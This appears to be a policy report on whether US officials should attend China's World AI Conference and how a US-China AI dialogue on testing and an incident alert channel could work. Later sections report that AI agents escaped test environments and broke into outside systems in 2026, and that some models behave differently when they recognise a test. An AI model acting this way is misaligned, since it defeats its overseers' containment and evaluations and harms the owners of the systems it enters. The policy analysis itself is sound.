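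Three other Americans did suggest going to WAIC, but for people outside government like themselves. Steven Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, and Karson Elmgren, a researcher on China, visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control over AI. They stressed that they had not traveled as government representatives. After returning, they wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that American researchers and policy practitioners "need to be in these rooms", and called the July conference the next opportunity for deeper discussions.

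Others have made more general appeals. In a speech at one of the 2026 forums, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig said that scientists, policymakers and governments must work together and not retreat behind rivalry (excerpted in Lessig (2026), *Competition alone won’t secure the future of AI*). A fellow of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favors military restraint, wrote in China Daily that the United States should re-engage in global governance of AI. Someone could agree with both and still oppose sending US officials to Shanghai, so neither appeal counts as support for a visit.

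The most useful criticism of American absence comes from Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), which says that US officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings where its members were present. The briefing recommends that American planners identify and approach these experts as well as the ministries. This is a good argument for sending CAISI's specialists to Shanghai. The case for sending a cabinet secretary mostly extends arguments that these analysts made for smaller steps.

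### Forms of attendance and what they commit Washington to

The most modest option is to send technical officials to the expert forums to ask questions but give no speeches. CAISI is the obvious agency to send them, since Asia Society describes it as the US government's largest group of experts in testing frontier models. Its staff would make no commitments for Washington and have little power to make any, because CAISI does not regulate AI companies and tests their models only by voluntary agreement. It would be an awkward diplomatic partner, since it also evaluates Chinese models and its findings have sometimes become political. The National Security Agency has AI experts too, but Asia Society considers an intelligence organization an unlikely participant in the early stages of a dialogue. Even observers would need to prepare, because a detailed question about one kind of cyberattack can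 reveal what American testers are worried about.

A diplomat could instead take a US seat at the High-Level Meeting and read a prepared statement, which would put an American position on the record without committing the government to anything new. Judging by the hosts' speakers, an assistant secretary of state would be of suitable rank. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), China's minister of science and technology and a vice foreign minister addressed the meeting in 2025. The foreign ministry's speaker in 2026 was an assistant minister.

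A speech by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, or by a cabinet secretary such as Bessent would attract far more attention. Other governments would study it as a statement of US policy, and the hosts would expect a visitor of similar rank the following year. Kratsios has warned that talks with China must not drift toward global AI governance, so he would also have to explain why he was speaking at a conference with "Global AI Governance" in its title. US law restricts his office's bilateral dealings with China, and Asia Society finds little sign that he has worked much on the governance of frontier models. Bessent leads the dialogue and would not have that problem, but he has many other duties and a small AI staff.

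Any of these visitors could also hold bilateral talks during the conference. The talks would require an agenda, instructions from each government and an agreement on what each side will tell the press, but neither side would have to concede anything. They would be most useful if Beijing sent the officials responsible for the dialogue, since others could only relay the American position to them.

Signing a joint text would commit Washington most, but the conference seldom offers foreign delegations one to sign. Concordia AI notes that even the 2025 action plan came out under the conference's name, not directly from China's central government. The agreement that governments did sign in Shanghai in 2026 founded WAICO. According to the chair's statement published by Jiemian, WAICO is open to all countries, so the United States could presumably apply, but membership would bring obligations under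 international law. Observers in international organizations can usually attend meetings without voting or accepting members' duties, which is why Graylin considers observer status a low-commitment option. The United States and China could also sign their own text on AI testing, but they wouldn't need a conference for that.

### Who has come from the United States

Several prominent Americans attended the conference in 2025. According to Concordia AI, which held its own forum there, they included former Google head Eric Schmidt, former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Patterson. In a public conversation with Harry Shum, another former Microsoft executive, Schmidt proposed red lines for AI, personnel exchanges and work on preventing proliferation. A US official could have raised the same subjects, but Concordia's long account mentions many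 Chinese officials and no serving US ones.

It also lists no representative of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The closest connection to a leading American laboratory was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI. He signed the Shanghai Consensus, which scientists issued just before the conference. Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* mentions Tesla and Amazon among the companies present, but both do business in China and had commercial reasons to come.

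Thome writes that American representation then declined, listing well-known Western guests of earlier years who did not come in 2026. The list only partly supports this, because it includes Henry Kissinger, who died in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton, who is British and Canadian. The absence of Schmidt and Musk is stronger evidence, but only about celebrities and former officials. Scholars still came. Lessig spoke, as did some of the analysts who later wrote about the event. American researchers also took part in WAIC Academic, a conference for research papers that accepted 57 of 282 submissions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role in the global* (2026). The city counted 432 foreign speakers, but its closing report does not break them down by country.

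It is unclear whether any serving US official attended in 2026. Graylin, Triolo and Samm Sacks describe no US delegation in their written accounts, but none of them set out to list the delegations. An employee of the US consulate in Shanghai could have sat in the audience without anyone reporting it. A senior official almost certainly did not speak, because the Chinese hosts would have had strong reason to publicize it.

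The State Department's concern about Italians attending the conference also suggests that it was unlikely to have sent a senior American there. *Washington's warning to Rome*, an article on the Italian news site Decode39, describes American concern about Italian participation, including that of Mario Nobile, the head of Italy's digital agency. US officials were even more worried about the business deals made around the event, which could spread Chinese AI in Europe without any government having decided to allow it.

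### What Shanghai offers that a bilateral meeting does not

The argument for sending officials depends on four claims: that official contact reduces risks both countries face, that the conference offers something an ordinary bilateral meeting does not, that Americans can attend without endorsing China's plans for governing AI, and that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

By starting a dialogue, both governments have more or less accepted that contact is useful, though its supporters do not always favor it because of shared risks. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that talks are how Americans "get visibility into where China is going". She added that people who are shut out cannot understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).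 Her argument is a good reason for an American official to go to Shanghai, but also a good reason for Chinese hosts to show that official less.

The case for the conference itself is that it brings together ministries, laboratories and safety researchers. In 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, organized a three-hour session there, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on safety. According to Concordia AI, an official of China's economic planning agency publicly confirmed for the first time that CnAISDA had government support. The head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an important state-affiliated institute, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

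US officials could learn this without attending, because the organizers put a full recording online. The private meetings are harder to replace. Hinton, Schmidt and Mundie met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, and Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, co-hosted a closed workshop where specialists from several continents discussed early warning and crisis coordination, a subject on which the two governments later reached an agreement.

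The 2026 conference brought together much the same community. According to Triolo, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, research institutes from Beijing, standards bodies and leading AI developers appeared together in technical workshops and policy discussions. Graylin heard several people volunteer support for an international standard for safety testing, modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thought that laboratories treated safety mainly as compliance with rules and that regulators cared chiefly about controlling information, whereas Triolo thought the safety community had begun to take cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control seriously.

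Graylin and Triolo may both be right, since Graylin cites contacts close to the regulators and Triolo focuses on the institutes that test models. Their disagreement is a reason to send several specialists who can talk to different groups and compare notes. A cabinet secretary with a day of scheduled meetings would probably hear only the official position.

A serious objection is that the people with the most power over Chinese AI may not attend the conference, or may not talk to foreigners there, so an American team could have excellent conversations with people who cannot change Chinese policy. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people who best understand frontier models often lack political authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. In China the second group includes the security ministries, the military and the Cyberspace Administration, which clears AI services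 for public use. A guest on the Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) explained that WAIC is largely Shanghai's own project, whereas the Cyberspace Administration runs a different event, the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen.

The bilateral dialogue under Bessent and He Lifeng lacks discussion among specialists, which a meeting in Shanghai would provide. This is a good reason to send a team from CAISI, but it does little to justify a visit by Bessent, who already has access to He Lifeng, a higher-ranking official than most of the Chinese officials he would meet at the conference.

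Supporters can also point out that WAIC takes place every year, so officials could plan for it even though the date moves somewhat. The conference would go ahead even if the trade talks collapsed, although American officials might well cancel their trip in such a crisis. Specialists who had met in Shanghai in earlier years would at least know whom to call.

Some of these benefits do not require officials. Kelly and his two colleagues spoke with Chinese researchers, officials and company representatives during a six-day trip in April, at a university forum in Shanghai and a think tank's forum in Beijing, but they could not speak for CAISI or agree on joint work with it. The obstacles on the American side predate the 2026 dialogue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already listed, among the difficulties facing CnAISDA's contacts abroad, the administration's preference for AI's opportunities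 over its dangers and hawkish attitudes in both countries. It expected the 2025 conference to show how seriously China's leaders took the new body. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes that conference as a chance for CnAISDA to meet foreign counterparts, and the American government seems to have missed that chance.

### Whether attendance amounts to endorsement

Opponents of a visit have good reason to worry that China would present an American official's attendance as approval of its plans. Xi said in his 2026 keynote that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reads as a pointed reference to the United States. An American secretary would have heard this from the front rows, though Xi also credited the United States as the birthplace of the field. A senior American's attendance would also help China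 gain trust among the richer countries of the Global North. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, told Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, that a lack of trust from those countries is China's biggest structural disadvantage.

Before the September summit, Chinese state media and other commentators said the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared that China was winning, and cited the partnerships China had just formed in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). This supports the concern that Chinese commentators would present US attendance at WAIC as a sign of fear. But they made this claim about a meeting in Washington, when no American official had gone to WAIC, so staying away does not prevent such claims.

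Several recent cases show what happens when a government attends a rival's event. At Britain's invitation, China sent a vice minister of science and technology to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it signed the summit's declaration along with the United States. Beijing had published its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks earlier, and it kept promoting that program until it founded WAICO. Signing the declaration therefore did not bring China into a British-led system. Britain still benefited, because it could say that both leading AI powers had come. Britain also kept some control over what China took part in. The second day's agreement on government testing of new models involved a smaller group of countries, without China.

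Vice President JD Vance's visit to the Paris summit in February 2025 shows how a guest can refuse to endorse the hosts' position. He told the audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, criticized heavy regulation, and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The United States then declined to sign the final statement, which China did sign. This approach has two problems as a model for Shanghai. Chinese state media could report only parts of such a speech, whereas a free press reported Vance's in full. And a visitor who uses a speech to distance the United States from the hosts is unlikely to make much progress with them on safety, the intended purpose of the trip.

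US officials have already attended meetings in Shanghai without much controversy. The State Department announced a delegation to the May 2026 meetings of APEC, which China was hosting that year. *US confirms delegation to Apec meeting in China* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that John Mills, the deputy assistant secretary of state for cyberspace and digital policy, and Casey Mace, the senior American official for APEC, were to lead the US team in Shanghai, where subjects included digitalization and telecommunications. Paige Willey, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, was to head the delegation to a forum on women and the economy in the same city, and deputy US trade representative Rick Switzer would go to nearby Suzhou. The department said the trip was meant to advance "America first" policies.

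These trips show that an American official can discuss digital policy in Shanghai without approving of Chinese policy. But the United States attends APEC as a member, and the members take turns as host, which the United States has done three times. WAIC is China's own event, and China decides who speaks and what the closing statement contains. So although the APEC meetings are a good precedent for the rank of a US delegation to WAIC, they are a poor guide to how the world would see it.

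The closest parallel to an American visit is China's participation in the G20 innovation ministers' meeting that Kratsios hosted in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September 2026. China joined the ministers' consensus statement on emerging technologies less than seven weeks after the founding of WAICO. The Washington Examiner commentary *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the meeting as the beginning of Trump's answer to WAICO and mentions China among the participants. It treats China's signature much as critics expect Chinese commentators to treat an American visit. China accepted that kind of publicity, and there is no sign that its policy suffered or that it gave up its own program by taking part.

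In all these cases the guest kept its own policy and the host gained some prestige. How much depends on the visitor's rank and the events they attend. A deputy assistant secretary at a workshop would give China very little. A cabinet secretary at the opening ceremony, the day after a signing ceremony for a Chinese-led organization, would have given it much more. None of these precedents involves a guest in quite that position. The United States could reduce China's gain in prestige by publishing its own account of the visit on the same day and by skipping the opening.

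### Costs, gains and the choice of visitor

Apart from prestige, the main diplomatic drawback is the effect on allies. Washington cannot easily discourage Italian officials from going to Shanghai and then send a secretary there. Other governments would reasonably conclude that the warnings no longer applied, and their companies might too. Sending a few specialists from CAISI would raise the same question, but the State Department could answer it by telling allies beforehand that the team was going to study testing methods.

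A senior visitor would also receive requests. Graylin ranked what Chinese contacts at the conference wanted from the United States, and put removing companies from American sanctions and export control lists first. A secretary could decline, but would still have to spend part of a short visit on a subject unrelated to safety. Technical staff could truthfully say that they had no power over the lists.

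Graylin describes the skeptics' case fairly. He writes that the cooperation China offers would require little of Beijing, while what it wants in return would matter a great deal to Washington, and that talks about safety could give respectability to Chinese controls on political content. He thinks the skeptics are right about China's motives but wrong about the consequences. He judges an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check what the other is doing. He suggests, for example, a shared vocabulary for AI incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognize. He compares these to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies while remaining adversaries.

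This is a sensible standard, but a speech in Shanghai would not meet it, because a speech creates no new way of checking anything. A working session might create one if American and Chinese specialists ran the same test on an openly available model and compared their results. The risk would be small, since both sides can already download such models.

Graylin also raises an objection he considers more fundamental than the skeptics'. He writes that the United States lacks both the officials to carry out a technical arrangement with China and the political coalition to sustain it. If he is right, a secretary could agree in Shanghai to a joint testing exercise and then find that no agency at home was clearly in charge of it. Asia Society's briefing draws a similar lesson from the 2024 Geneva talks, which had both presidents' support but did not survive a change of administration. It attributes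 this mainly to the talks being run by generalist diplomats and security staff rather than by institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

On this evidence, the benefits of sending a small technical team probably outweigh the drawbacks, because both are modest and the team would learn things the US government does not know. The case for sending a cabinet secretary is much weaker. It would be stronger if specialists had already prepared a result that needed a senior official's approval, and if there were a reason to give that approval in Shanghai.

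### What remains of the proposal after the New York talks

Before September 2026, supporters of a visit could argue that the two governments had no regular official contact on AI and that WAIC offered an opportunity for it. That argument no longer held after the New York talks. Before those talks began, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) offered advice for them, recommending that the two countries define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

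Yet the year's summits and talks made a modest visit easier to defend. Trump went to China twice in 2026, so it would be hard to argue that sending a few CAISI specialists to Shanghai would add to Beijing's prestige. The specialists could also travel as part of an agreed dialogue rather than as guests of a Chinese initiative. The alert channel and the promised comparison of testing methods would give them an agenda, which American visitors in July 2026 would have lacked.

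WAIC would then be one possible date for a working group that also met elsewhere. The usefulness of meeting there would depend on whether Bessent and He had appointed the group by the summer and whether its Chinese members would be in Shanghai anyway. If the group did not yet exist, the Americans could still use a visit to find out which Chinese institutions were able to do the work, but they could not expect to settle anything.

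As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Washington planned to take part in WAIC 2027, and the Shanghai government had not given a date for the conference when it closed the 2026 event. If the organizers keep to July, the conference will follow the second session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) places in New York in May 2027. That dialogue is open to all 193 UN members. It would be a less sensitive place for American and Chinese specialists to meet first, but it would give the Americans access to far fewer of China's laboratories than WAIC would. To use both occasions, the two governments would have to choose their specialists by the spring.

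## Which AI risks the two governments could discuss, and how an incident alert would work

Wherever American and Chinese specialists meet, they will need to choose which subjects to discuss, because the dialogue's mandate to exchange views on "risks and benefits" excludes almost nothing. Officials in both countries speak of shared risks. But even when a danger worries both governments, they can work on it together only if the harm could spread from one country to the other, neither government wants it to happen, and information from one would help the other prevent it.

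### Which risks the two countries share

Cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists meet all three conditions. The attackers can strike from anywhere, banks and power companies in both countries run much of the same software, and a government that learns of a new method of attack can warn the other. AI has made such warnings more urgent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. Their research agenda, the Singapore Consensus, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. Its priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. Hacking by the two governments does not meet the conditions, because each wants its own operations to succeed and has reasons to keep some software flaws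 secret.

The two governments could also discuss biological weapons made with the help of AI, since an epidemic would not stop at a border and neither government would want terrorists to start one. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, discusses biological and cyber risks as shared concerns in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Neither side could safely tell the other exactly how a model helped a would-be attacker, because that account would be close to a set of instructions. But they could compare defenses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or filtering dangerous material out of training data.

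The two governments could usefully discuss loss of control if officials define it by events that have already happened. In 2026, AI agents got out of American test environments and entered outside systems. Nobody wanted that, and an account of how an agent got out would help other developers contain theirs. But the term also covers a future system that is far more capable than people and resists correction. Nobody yet knows how to prevent that, so neither government has much information to share beyond research results.

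A recent near miss shows that the two governments have a common interest in preventing military errors involving AI. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), citing CNN's reporting, says that in the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

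People were in charge at every stage of that episode, so a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would not have prevented the error. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a similar danger: existing systems can amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. AI in nuclear decisions therefore passes the test, and so does the narrower problem of military mistakes based on AI output. Officers could tell each other how they check AI-assisted reports, without revealing secret sources. Most other military uses of AI fail the test because each side wants its own systems to outperform the other's.

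The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports proposals to put nuclear systems off limits and to require human control over consequential cyberattacks. These would be promises about how the two states behave, so specialists could not settle them by sharing information.

Election interference fails the test. The harm crosses borders easily, but American intelligence agencies have accused China of covert influence campaigns, which Beijing denies. A US official who received a Chinese warning about fake election videos would have to wonder whether another Chinese agency had made them. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), the deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University, proposes joint responses to AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes, but lists them alongside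 fraud as misuse by terrorists and criminal groups. Deepfakes used for fraud would pass the test, since both governments want to catch the perpetrators.

For *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues or AI safety work to rate twelve possible dialogue topics from 1 to 5, for feasibility and for value. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The leading topics for feasibility and value combined were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. The respondents were all Kimmel's contacts or people they referred, and the official group included no Chinese officials, so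 the poll is better evidence of American experience than of what Beijing would accept.

### A narrow agenda and a far-reaching one

Even for risks that pass the test, the two governments would have to decide whether to exchange information or bargain over limits. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favor exchanging information. They want technical experts from the relevant agencies to meet regularly and describe how they assess and reduce a short list of dangers. The list includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and reliability failures, such as defective code or mistaken recommendations that could damage critical infrastructure. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda and would not press China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download and modify.

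MacCarthy and Schonander take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would adopt a safety measure because it finds the measure useful, not in return for action by the other, so it wouldn't need to check whether the other had done the same. They interpret the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons as parallel action, because both governments already wanted humans to control the weapons and negotiated only when and how to say so.

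This approach avoids the problem of verification, but it gives no assurance to a government or company that would slow down if its rivals did. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from that lack of assurance in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that regards AI far beyond human abilities as a threat to human survival. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable and that developers are not on course to learn to control such AI in time. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to progress toward it.

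The agreement would ban developers from training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would need approval and monitoring, and below 10^22 they could train freely. The coalition would also restrict research toward superintelligence. Outside monitored facilities, it would prohibit any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

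The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at a common level of precision. At half that speed, a hidden cluster of sixteen would take about two weeks to reach the lower training limit of 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large collections of chips, which are expensive and hard to hide.

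Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and useful AI capabilities, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and require political will that does not exist. It would also ban training runs of a size that developers have already carried out. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, four times the proposed maximum. Better algorithms would weaken the limits over time, because developers could get more capable models from the same amount of computing.

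If the chance of extinction is around 10 percent, comparing test methods is far too little, and MacCarthy and Schonander do not answer that argument. But the evidence supports their case about what the two governments can do now. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. He said the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. A halt would also require definitions both governments accepted and inspectors who understood each other's computing centers. The governments have neither, and regular technical exchange is one way to start developing them.

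The Center for American Progress has proposed a middle course. It wants the two governments to agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" and to set up a working group on slowing AI development if such a threat appears. The phrase comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers took as China's conditions. In it, CCTV asked Washington to distinguish real threats from technological competition and to show that any rules also bound American companies. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but warns against moving toward enforceable limits, since other countries could use American restraint to catch up. A working group on slowing development would go too far for R Street, though agreeing on a definition of a threat need not limit anyone.

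The two governments have mostly chosen the narrow agenda, with one exception. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought it unreasonable to expect a crisis management mechanism with defined red lines from the next phase of talks. They suggested only that the two sides might contact each other about urgent developments. The alert channel the governments agreed to in September is closer to that suggestion than to red lines, but it will probably require some common definition of a serious incident.

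One objection from WAIC 2026 is that Chinese officials will have little interest in talks framed around loss of control. Graylin's view that Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as compliance supports this objection. Officials may also suspect that the topic is a pretext for restraining Chinese companies. Xi's repeated phrase about human control is evidence against the objection, though its meaning is ambiguous.

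The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party has its own reason to care, because a runaway system that caused chaos across the country could threaten the party's rule. The party probably considers a rushed American model the most likely source. This is a guess about Chinese thinking, but it suggests that American officials could leave superintelligence aside and begin with agents that have broken into other organizations' systems. Xiao similarly treats the problem as a malfunction of advanced systems and proposes work on testing, incident reporting and release practices. If Beijing still showed no interest, the objection would have proved right, but Washington would have lost little by trying.

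### What an exchange on testing could include

Bessent expects the dialogue to cover best practices for testing models before release, but the two governments test for different things. CAISI mainly examines what a model can do. Under agreements with developers, its specialists check whether a model can break into computer systems or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. They also check how easily users can get around the model's safeguards.

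Chinese regulators mainly examine what a model will say. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must complete a security assessment, and TC260-003, a 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, explains how. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political content to discrimination and privacy violations, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Some Chinese institutes also test for dangerous capabilities, but those tests are not central to the approval process.

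The useful exchange would concern dangerous capabilities and control, since an American tester would gain little from a list of forbidden political topics. Neither side publishes much information. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to a Concordia AI count cited in a column in Jewish World Review, though developers may test more than they publish. The US government has kept its framework for reviewing American models secret, so it would be poorly placed to demand full openness from Beijing.

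General methods would be the safest to share. At the event that China Daily covered, Sheehan named two problems that testers everywhere face. Some models behave differently once they recognize a test, so good behavior during testing may prove little. Developers also have trouble building sandboxes (closed environments for testing agents) that can confine a capable model. Advice on either problem would make the other country's models safer without making them much more powerful. The Singapore Consensus gives both a high priority, which suggests that Chinese and American researchers already agree they are important.

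Specialists could also compare how they design uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker. In a typical study, one group of volunteers attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, and another group does so without it. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. American and Chinese teams could discuss how many volunteers they need, how to choose them and how large a difference should delay a release, without sharing dangerous details of the task.

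Other kinds of testing knowledge would help a rival build stronger models. For example, testers might build a simulated company network and a program that automatically detects whether an agent has broken in. A developer could then use reinforcement learning to teach a model to hack, by running it on this network thousands of times and rewarding every success. Testers also search for the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability, and a competitor could use those to improve a product.

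Some results would also help attackers. Records of successful attempts to bypass safeguards show others how to do the same, and a detailed set of questions about making a pathogen reveals which steps experts consider hardest. The two sides should therefore keep these records and questions to themselves, along with any unfixed software flaws.

The Center for American Progress would go further and have both countries publish their latest research on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) and control. It argues that better techniques give no country or company a lasting competitive advantage, and that keeping them secret makes everyone else's models more dangerous. The argument is good for research on containing agents but weaker for alignment, because training models on human feedback began partly as alignment research and also made chatbots much more useful to customers.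 American companies would therefore have reason to resist a blanket promise to publish everything.

Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested at the same event that the two governments begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including discussion of material that is already public. Such talks would reveal almost nothing new, but they would show whether the two sides understood terms such as "incident" and "containment" in the same way. The alert channel would also require a shared understanding of these terms.

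### The alert channel step by step

Ruhl (2024) proposed a direct line for AI incidents in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, a few weeks after the Geneva meeting and before the agreement. Both governments have since announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents, and Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes noted in November that public statements did not define a serious incident, name the staff or explain what should follow an alert. As far as the public knows, the rest of the design remains open.

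Bessent's descriptions of what would trigger an alert differ. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). In November he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's models. The false report about the Chinese ship could have counted under the September description, but the November one seems to refer to laboratory accidents. Wang thinks the main unsettled question is who judges how serious a threat is, and writes that China does not want one side to define this alone.

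The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a possible model, and both countries belong to it. Governments negotiated it within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union did not disclose until two days later, after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. The convention requires a government to notify others when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance for another State". It does not require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may do so.

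A similar rule for AI could require an alert when an AI system has acted outside its operators' limits, or an attacker has used one, and this has caused or may cause serious harm in the other country. The words "may cause" would be important because the sender often wouldn't know how far an agent had gone. AI incidents are much harder to judge than radiation. Governments can measure radiation, compare it with established dose limits and detect a neighbor's accident themselves, whereas an intrusion by an AI agent can go unnoticed for months. The two governments would probably need to agree in advance on a list of examples of incidents that require an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, wants a system for classifying incidents, along with designated contacts and emergency procedures.

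**Sender.** The alert would go from one government to the other, but neither has publicly named an office to send or receive it. A common model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987 and which exchange messages about arms control agreements around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) points out that those governments were reporting on their own weapons. Private companies, however, develop the most advanced AI, and Washington learned of some break-ins only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed argues that a channel on this model is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. That goes a little too far, since a government could still pass on what companies volunteer, but without such rules it could not promise to report every serious incident.

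The governments have not published a format for incident alerts. Under the nuclear convention, states report the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely cause, how it may develop and what protective measures are under way. An AI alert could follow this list and add technical traces, such as network addresses, that the receiver could use to recognize the AI agent's activity. It should also state whether the agent is still running and whether any government ordered its actions.

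That last statement is both the most valuable part of the message and the hardest to believe. Xiao warns that under strategic distrust a government may have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. A message that an intrusion was an accident could prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The receiver would have more reason to believe it if it came before the victim had complained and included details the receiver could check, such as when the agent's activity stopped.

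**Deadline.** Neither Bessent's "swiftly" nor the nuclear convention's requirement to notify "forthwith" specifies a number of hours. For AI, the deadline should run from when the government learns of an incident, since companies have discovered some break-ins long after they happened. The government could send a short warning within hours, even if it understood little of the cause, and a fuller account within days.

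No publicly known rule requires the receiver of an alert to answer it. The nuclear convention requires a government that has sent an alert to respond promptly to requests for more information, and the same duty would be a reasonable minimum for AI alerts. The receiver should at least acknowledge the message and tell the sender whether it sees the same activity on its own networks. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose building that understanding through a standing forum, which would work out shared definitions and notification procedures and review incidents afterward.

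**Secrecy.** The governments have not announced rules on who may see an alert or what the receiver may do with it. Under the nuclear convention, governments may use the information freely unless the sender provides it in confidence. AI alerts would need stricter rules, because a description of a break-in can reveal a software flaw that others have not fixed. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report newly discovered flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, and American analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence services use these reports. US agencies also keep some flaws secret for use in their own operations. The sender should therefore explain in the first message how to detect and stop the agent, but not how it got in, at least until the software's maker has issued a fix.

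### The 2026 break-ins as an example

Models from several American companies entered outside systems during tests in 2026. The two governments had no working channel at the time, but these accidents can be used as real cases to examine what one would have required.

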